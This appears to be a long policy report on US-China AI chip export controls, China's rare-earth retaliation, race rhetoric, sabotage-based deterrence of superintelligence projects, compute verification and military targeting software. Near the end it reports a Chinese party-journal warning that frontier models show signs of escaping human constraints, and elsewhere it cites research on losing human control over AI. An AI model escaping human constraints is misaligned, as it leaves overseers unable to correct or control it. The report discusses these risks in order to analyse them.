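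Ding's theory of diffusion supports selling chips abroad less than it seems to, because he means the spread of a technology within a country's own economy. Sacks, who said that diffusion "is how technology companies win" in remarks reported by MeriTalk, means the spread of American products abroad. Chips sold to China would run Chinese factories and hospitals, so on Ding's account they would add to Chinese power. His theory better supports training engineers at home. But it also weakens the case for denying China chips, because it implies that a lead of a few years at the frontier is worth little if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did.

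Sacks has a simpler reason for rejecting the comparison with nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI has military uses, but told Hewitt that it is primarily a consumer technology and that the best models are the ones anybody can use. That last point stopped being true four months later, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to hack. The model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser.

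### The precedent of encryption

The United States has treated a commercial information technology as a weapon before. Until 1996 most strong encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, was on the US Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. Only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, were easy to export. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, from about a trillion at 40 bits to about 300 trillion trillion times as many at 128 bits. Netscape offered a 128-bit web browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days, using computers at his workplace.

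Export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and MIT Press later printed its source code as a book, which the rules did not cover. Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software, and in 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most products of any strength after a single review.

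American software companies complained, as Nvidia does now, that foreign rivals would take their business. The 40-bit browser, like the H20, was deliberately weakened for export. The parallel fails because chips are much harder to copy than software. Anyone could copy PGP at no cost, and a few good programmers could write a substitute, but making a rival to the H100 takes a kind of factory that only a handful of firms can run. Encryption is a closer precedent for embargoes on AI models, whose weights are files that can be copied.

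The encryption controls also partly worked. Weak keys remained standard in exported products for most of the 1990s, and Amodei's argument needs chip controls to last only a few years. But the encryption controls left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

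### Why the answer depends on forecasts

Denying China American chips brings the largest benefits early, before China can build its own supply, and the drawbacks grow as Huawei gains customers and experience. Selling the chips gives China computing power immediately, while the benefits of the market position gained in return arrive over many years. Two people who agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore disagree about whether to sell if one expects AI to transform war by 2028 and the other expects gradual change over thirty years.

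In February 2026 Brookings used Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios to argue for looser controls. It accepted that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were imminent. But it thought that progress from scaling had stalled and the leading models were becoming interchangeable, in which case strict controls would mainly give Chinese chipmakers the high end of their home market.

The conditional argument is sound, but the forecast was wrong. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within two months, and models have kept improving quickly since. Rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is near, but it removes the reason Brookings gave for thinking it distant. By the same reasoning, the case for relaxing the controls is now weaker.

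Huang disputes the argument that the United States should withhold chips from China because powerful AI may arrive soon. When Patel suggested that the next few years would be critical because of models that can hack, Huang replied that this made it all the more important for the world's AI to run on American technology. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese model trained on Nvidia's chips from attacking American software. Huang said there was "no guarantee either way", and that the way to prevent such attacks was for American and Chinese researchers to agree on what AI should not do.

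## China's case against the controls and its countermeasures

The Chinese government accepts export controls in principle. In *China's Export Controls* (2021), the State Council Information Office called them a "standard international practice", nine months before the first American rule on AI chips. Beijing objects that Washington has used controls meant for weapons against China's economy. It has since built similar controls of its own, which halted some foreign car factories in 2025.

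### The official position

Chinese officials regularly accuse the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) did so in September 2025, after BIS added more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. A Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated the phrase in November 2026 about the new rule on rented computing power, which he called "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

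The State Council set out China's argument in an April 2025 white paper on trade with the United States (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The white paper accuses Washington of creating a "tiered structure" in AI by controlling both chips and models, favouring some countries and denying developing countries, including China, the chance to advance. This was a fair description of the AI Diffusion Rule, then three months old, which sorted countries into groups with different access to chips.

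The State Council also criticizes how the United States applies the controls. It complains that US officials add companies to the Entity List on confidential evidence and under unclear criteria, and that companies can hardly ever get off it. It calls the foreign direct product rule and the rule on American content an abuse of long-arm jurisdiction, because they let Washington decide on sales between two other countries. And it cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that estimated American companies' losses at about $130 billion in market value.

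China proposes open access to AI as an alternative to export controls. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI "an international public good" and asks governments to remove barriers to technology and help poorer countries build data centres. China has also made this argument at the United Nations, where the General Assembly has passed China's resolution on the peaceful use of technology several times since 2021.

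The texts contain some large exceptions. The action plan supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. In the arms control white paper that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in late 2025, China claims a right to develop technology "for peaceful purposes". In the same chapter, it says that it is building AI into its armed forces, though it denies joining an arms race. A right to peaceful use does not settle the dispute with Feith or Sullivan, who doubt that anyone can separate a chip's peaceful and military uses.

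### What Chinese scholars and developers say

Chinese scholars tend to attribute the controls to American politics. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the Commerce Department had issued the November 2026 rule hastily, under domestic pressure and amid rivalry between departments. He has some evidence for this, since BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule. Other experts in the article predicted that the new restrictions would not stop Chinese AI from developing steadily.

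People who build the models have been less confident. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less. Both men contradicted the official line that the controls do not work, and both knew of the shortage firsthand, so their accounts deserve more weight than those of the newspaper's experts.

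### Dependence as a weakness

Many in Beijing instead conclude from the shortage that China should never have relied on American suppliers. President Xi Jinping said in 2016 that the country's greatest hidden danger was that others controlled its core technology. Two years later the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had violated sanctions on Iran. ZTE shut down its main operations within weeks and restarted only after President Trump intervened and the company paid a $1 billion fine. In 2019 the department restricted American sales to Huawei as well.

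The government has responded by funding a domestic chip industry and then guaranteeing it customers. The third round of its national chip investment fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Chip designers also get easier access to the stock market and help with energy costs. In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from any site less than 30% complete.

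Beijing has also discouraged private companies from buying the chips that Washington was willing to sell. When the Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20 in 2025, American officials talked of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says the government probably also told firms privately not to buy it. By November 2025 Beijing had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

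China resisted the H200 in the same way. In January 2026, Reuters reported, customs officials told agents that the chip was not permitted to enter China, and other officials told technology firms to buy it only when necessary. Washington had also made sales harder by attaching conditions, such as the disclosure of customers, that Beijing was unlikely to let Chinese companies accept.

These restrictions are hard to reconcile with the complaint that America is depriving China of technology, because in these cases China deprived its own developers, including some who were short of chips. The policy makes sense if officials value a reliable supply in ten years over a better model next year. American suppliers were not reliable, because their government had changed its mind twice in one year.

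Beijing also tries to keep Chinese AI in China. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It went further with Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese engineers that had moved to Singapore before Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Commerce Ministry opened a review in January 2026, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Beijing can evidently still control a company's technology after the company moves abroad, much as Washington can control chips made in Taiwan.

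### China's own chokepoint

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. Car motors, wind turbines, missile guidance systems and data centres use these magnets. According to the International Energy Agency's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), China accounted for about 60% of the mining of magnet metals in 2024, 91% of the refining and 94% of magnet production. Two decades earlier, it made about half of the magnets.

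In December 2024, Beijing used minerals for the first time to retaliate directly against chip controls. One day after BIS extended its rules to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and military equipment.

The controls of 4 April 2025 were broader. An exporter in China now needed a licence to ship seven of the heavier rare earths, or their compounds, metals and magnets, to any country, and had to tell the ministry who would use them. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that some firms regarded this information as sensitive. The controls came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and were more a reply to those tariffs than to the chip rules.

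Exports fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere could not get enough magnets, and some slowed or shut factories. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, reported disruption at BMW, Suzuki and Ford, ranging from minor delays at suppliers to month-long halts for particular models. Even after trade recovered, rare earths cost up to six times as much in Europe as in China. Delays in licensing alone could have caused much of this damage, even if every application was approved, because factories that keep small stocks cannot wait for paperwork.

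On 9 October 2025 the ministry announced a second round of controls that closely resembled the American system. Under the main rule, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign manufacturer would need Beijing's permission to export a listed product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value. Goods that foreigners made with Chinese refining or magnet technology would also need permission. The ministry would in principle refuse exports to military users, and to companies on its export control lists and their subsidiaries owned 50% or more. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it would review case by case any export for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses.

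Six months after the State Council condemned two American rules on foreign products as long-arm jurisdiction, the Commerce Ministry adopted both, along with the rule on half-owned subsidiaries that BIS had introduced ten days earlier. The package also covered five more metals, including holmium, which magnet makers had been adopting as a substitute for the metals restricted in April. Its restrictions on refining equipment would have slowed the construction of plants outside China.

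### The truce and its renewal

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed on a truce. On 7 November 2025 China suspended the October controls for a year. Most of them had not yet taken effect, as they were due to start on 8 November or 1 December. China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The United States suspended the BIS subsidiaries rule.

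The suspension did not cover the April licences. According to 段's *美中稀土戰暫停*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the White House described a promise of general licences as effectively removing the April controls, but Beijing had not confirmed this. China also kept its ban on supplying American military users. Triolo quotes a senior Chinese trade official as saying "we cannot have rare earths coming back to us in missile guidance systems".

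With the October rules suspended, Beijing's remaining measures came close to the narrower of the two American policies, which denies goods to the army rather than to the whole industry. Like Washington, Beijing has difficulty finding out where goods end up, but the licence applications it receives help. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, observes that they have given China a much more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products.

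China kept imposing restrictions during the truce. SIPRI describes restrictions on Japan, after its prime minister spoke about intervening in a conflict over Taiwan, and on European companies, over arms sales to the island. In June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). American officials complained that China was not delivering the minerals it had promised.

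The one-year terms ran out in November 2026, and both governments chose a short extension over a new agreement. On 9 November China prolonged the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027. A week later BIS issued its rule on rented computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule ran counter to what the two leaders had agreed. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of the gallium ban lapse on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. The extension covers only the ban aimed at the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who points out that general licensing and the prohibition on military users remain.

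Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* gives several explanations for this restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while different American agencies decided what they wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also has to prepare for a party congress in 2027 and is due to meet Trump again in December. Trump had also persuaded Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive soon after his resignation, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called "a huge victory" for the Chinese.

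The episode roughly indicates how much power the chokepoint gives China. In 2025, the threat of a broad rare earth embargo helped make Washington suspend a rule already in effect. In 2026, the threat did not prevent a new rule, even though the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

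China's use of the chokepoint also encourages other countries to find other suppliers, much as the chip controls push customers toward Huawei. New magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025. But new mines take about eight years on average, and planned magnet capacity outside China lags behind planned mining and refining, so China's leverage should last for some time.

### Does the yard keep growing?

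Triolo blames this exchange of restrictions largely on how Washington has applied Sullivan's "small yard, high fence" formula. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo argues that once officials declared chips, chipmaking machines, AI, biotechnology and green technology matters of national security, the controls expanded to cover entire supply chains. BIS has added more than a thousand Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2022. The Pentagon has linked consumer companies such as Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to China's military, although it withdrew an updated list in February 2026 under pressure from the White House.

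He thinks fixed technical limits are part of the cause. The 2022 rules treated logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making them at 7 and 5. A limit that starts out behind the industry catches more ordinary products every year. His clearest example of harm is the controls on memory factories. A Chinese factory that cannot buy American machines has to try Chinese ones, which helps the makers of those machines improve until they can compete abroad. He would lift the memory controls, move the limit for logic chips to 3 or 2 nanometres and have a standing panel of engineers revise it regularly.

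His account of retaliation is only partly right. The gallium ban and the October controls followed new American export rules within days, but the April controls, which did the most damage, followed the tariffs. Narrower American export controls would probably not have prevented them. His argument about memory chips is stronger because it rests on restrictions creating customers for Chinese toolmakers, whatever Beijing's motives.

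The dates support Sullivan's reply that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology across ten industries, the following year. Both also came before the measures against ZTE and Huawei. The early programmes lacked willing buyers because Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia chips, until the controls and then Beijing's own purchase restrictions created demand for domestic ones.

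Triolo's remedy therefore has the same problem as Sacks's plan to sell older chips. Even if American controls did much to turn China's self-reliance from a plan into a working market, relaxing them would not necessarily reverse that change.

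## The case for mutual limits

Denying China chips, selling them to China and replacing them with Chinese ones are all ways of competing. Two smaller groups want to restrain the competition itself. One argues that the "AI race" is partly a story promoted by people who gain from it, and that governments may create the race by believing in it. The other takes the comparison between AI and weapons further than Sullivan or Amodei do. It argues that if advanced AI could let one country dominate the rest, rivals would have reason to stop that country by force, and every country might be safer under an agreement that limited them all.

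### Can talk of a race create one?

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. A race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and brings governments closer to conflict. Rhetoric can do some of this damage even if nobody is racing.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built a large force of its own.

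Much of the evidence that the AI race is similarly exaggerated concerns who has promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Altman said his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up, and one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.

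China's published plans emphasise goals other than AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about using AI across industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one national project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage concluding that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

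This is good evidence about Chinese policy so far, but it doesn't settle what China would do with more chips. A country that cannot buy enough of them has good reason to concentrate on factories and applications. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, making much the same point about Chinese developers. Advocates of denial can therefore claim that the controls are the reason China is not racing. Anyone who wants to relax the controls has to show that China's priorities would stay the same afterward.

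The rhetoric also affects debate inside China. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant said that America's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules there.

### Does dropping safety rules help a country win?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, assumes for the sake of argument that the two countries are competing, and asks whether a government gains security by removing safety rules to develop AI faster. He calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if the rules slow developers down, the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and the faster country ends up safer.

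He rejects all three assumptions. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules can attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Weaker oversight also makes it easier for everyone, including a country's enemies, to get tools for hacking, propaganda and biological weapons.

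He takes the figures on the gap from Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which compared ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes measure which answers people prefer, so a small gap in ratings could hide a larger one on difficult technical work. The carmaker example shows that rules can help an industry, but carmaking is very different from frontier AI. Still, Chinese developers have repeatedly come close to American models within months, which casts doubt on a lasting lead.

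The speed Abiri describes also limits what one country's rules can do. If a rival with no safety rules reaches the same capability a few months later, strict American rules delay the danger only by those months. The argument therefore supports rules that both countries adopt more strongly than it supports American rules alone.

### The security dilemma

A government that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe even if nobody wanted a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is worst when other countries cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, because a data centre that serves hospitals looks much like one used to plan missile strikes. Washington describes its chip controls as protection, while Beijing sees them as an attack on its economy.

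Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability. Each side may therefore overrate its own strength, and both could enter a war expecting to win. The paper also describes fears that AI will find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search. But a government that merely believes its weapons are vulnerable may fire them early in a crisis.

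Rendall and colleagues see losing human control over AI as a danger of racing, along with war and defeat. A country that wins by neglecting safety could build a system that no country can control. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they want Washington to avoid provoking it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, assumes the opposite, that a race for superintelligence is a real prospect. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Two months before the paper came out, he had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

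The best-known idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. If one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spies and insiders, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and then attack power supplies or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Every government expects this, which should deter them all from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in this position, and it opposes a government crash programme to build superintelligence because such a programme would invite these attacks. To make the arrangement more stable, it recommends that governments agree which actions would bring which responses and build large data centres away from cities.

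Alongside deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends non-proliferation, which means tracking advanced chips as carefully as nuclear material and protecting model weights from theft, mainly to keep both away from terrorists and rogue states. It also recommends strengthening American competitiveness, partly by making more chips in the United States in case a war cuts off supply from Taiwan. It supports continued American competition but opposes a bid for domination.

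### When sabotage would pay: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Country A leads in AI and has begun a project that might give it a decisive lead over country B. B scores its future at 100 if the project fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the project has probability p of succeeding and B does nothing, B's expected score is 100 − 100p.

If B sabotages the project now, it halves A's chance of success, but retaliation and the added risk of war lower B's payoff by 20 points whatever happens, so B's expected payoff is 80 − 50p. Over the next year A will harden its sites and store copies of its work elsewhere. Sabotage after that would cut A's chance by only a quarter, and B's expected payoff would be 80 − 75p.

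| Chance of a decisive lead (p) | B does nothing | B sabotages now | B sabotages in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Below 40%, B does best to leave A alone. Above it, B does best to strike immediately.

B might prefer to wait and learn more. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, and will know which in a year. If sabotage would work as well in a year as it does now, B should wait. It would do nothing if p were 20%, scoring 80, and strike if p were 100%, scoring 30, for an average of 55, against 50 for striking now. But sabotage is weaker later, so the score when p is 100% falls to 5 and the average to 42.5. B therefore strikes now, despite an even chance that the project does not justify it.

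Whether the threat of sabotage stops A depends on how much a decisive lead is worth to A. Suppose p is 60%, and sabotage cuts A's chance of success to 30% and does 20 points of damage. If the lead is worth an extra 50 points, A's expected gain is 15 points, which is less than the damage, so A should not start. If the lead is worth an extra 100 points, the expected gain is 30 points, and A goes ahead even knowing that B will attack.

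Chip controls affect p. If B cannot get enough chips to catch up, any lead A gains is more likely to be decisive, so an effective embargo gives B more reason to sabotage A's project. Inspections have the opposite effect. If they let B confirm that A's project is staying below an agreed size, p falls and B no longer gains by attacking.

### Objections to deterrence

Mutual assured destruction works by retaliation, so a government has to notice that missiles have hit it and then fire back. Sabotage has to come before the harm, so a rival must judge how close a project is to success, and it could easily be wrong because AI capability is so hard to measure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that huge data centres are hard to hide, that states spy on each other constantly, and that a threat can deter without being certain. But in the invented example, uncertainty also leads B to attack a project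 that may be no great threat.

Preventive sabotage has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. Such attacks delay a programme, but an AI developer with backup copies of its weights might recover much faster than a nuclear programme would.

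A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AGI because the first country to build it would gain so much. Each government would rush to launch an unsafe system to keep the other from launching first. This is the case in which A's prize is worth 100 points. Sabotage is supposed to make such a rush futile, so the objection holds only if governments doubt that sabotage would work. After Stuxnet and Osirak, they might reasonably doubt it.

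Other critics doubt the premise. Another Lowy Institute article points out that Chinese developers are following close behind and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If an AI lead would be similarly short-lived, p is small and sabotage is unnecessary. That would also weaken the strongest argument for denying China chips, Amodei's, which depends on a lead that lasts long enough to matter.

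### From export controls to an agreement

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most members promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for chips. Each country would regulate its own frontier training runs, and an international agency would check its regulations. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

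Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He regards the American controls of 2022 and 2023 as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

The American controls, however, do not offer chips in return for accepting oversight, as Belfield's scheme would. Under general denial, China gets no chips regardless of how it behaves, so the controls give it no reason to accept limits. A bargain like Belfield's would require Washington to be willing to sell and Beijing, which has told its own companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, to trust the supply. China also has equal standing in the nuclear treaty as one of five recognised nuclear powers, and is unlikely to accept a lesser position in a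 chip agreement that America leads.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using similar tools to stop the largest training runs everywhere. It cites possible limits of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at the second limit would reach the first in about 28 hours. Because better methods let developers do more with the same compute, the paper calls for experts to revise the limits regularly. This is one of the weakest points in the nuclear comparison, since the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall every year.

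Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly for such reasons, and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could begin with visits to data centres, electricity readings and cloud companies' billing records. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing chips by how ready they are, and puts these three among those that governments can use now. Electricity readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, but software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests the software was right 95% of the time, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to disguise their work.

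Checking a chip's location should soon be possible, and would help to catch smugglers. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers around the world would be enough, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would cost under $1 million to operate for several years.

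Enforcing a treaty that limits training would also require verifying what the chips are computing, and the tools for this are far from ready. Engineers have proposed tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, records that prove how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip when its licence expires. Nvidia's H100 has a secure mode that can confirm what software it is running, but the versions Ansari reviewed did not work across many chips at once, as frontier training requires. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034, which would be too late if Amodei's forecasts are right.

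A government could also take apart its own chips to defeat the meters. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips is impractical, and that inspectors only need the tampering to leave traces, as in nuclear inspections. He is more worried about training spread across many sites. Developers have already used computers on different continents to train models with 10 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. If the method keeps improving, there may be no large site to inspect.

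### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are discussing much smaller steps. AI was among the subjects when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

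Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next stage on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says that a new dialogue on "superintelligence" should prevent misunderstandings and let the United States and China exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A warning channel could help in a security dilemma, because a government told promptly about a runaway system is less likely to mistake it for an attack. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

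Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS issued its rule on rented computing power. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and leave drones to choose the targets. Either version would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by examining a weapon whether a person will make the decision in wartime.

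None of these agreements limits chips, training or model capabilities. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

Warnings about AI in official Chinese writing have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never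 discuss limits because they do not take the danger seriously.

Talks among larger groups of countries have moved slowly. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Armies already use weapons with some of these abilities, so commanders will have years of experience with them before any rules take effect.

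## Does AI give an advantage in combat?

Advocates of denying China chips assume that AI shapes military power, but the operations Feith described to the Senate do not show how much AI contributed compared with spies and cheap drones. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran are a better test because armies there have used AI for more distinct jobs: finding and ranking targets, steering weapons, and planning operations. AI has let small staffs direct a great many strikes and seems to let ordinary drone pilots hit their targets about as often as good ones, but neither gain has yet ended a war.

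### Finding and ranking targets

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped with the early work but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American data company, took over. The military now uses the resulting software, the Maven Smart System, to direct strikes.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Maven gathers feeds from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024. Computer-vision models trained on labelled images of objects such as vehicles and missile launchers draw a box around each suspected target, and an analyst checks the label. When the user selects a target, the software lists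 the aircraft and weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, time and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen, whereas staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The best-known measure of the gain from AI comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Palantir, which sells Maven, claims a much larger gain. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, as reported in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Assuming eight-hour days and weekends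 off, that is a thousandfold saving in labour, about ten times what the exercises showed.

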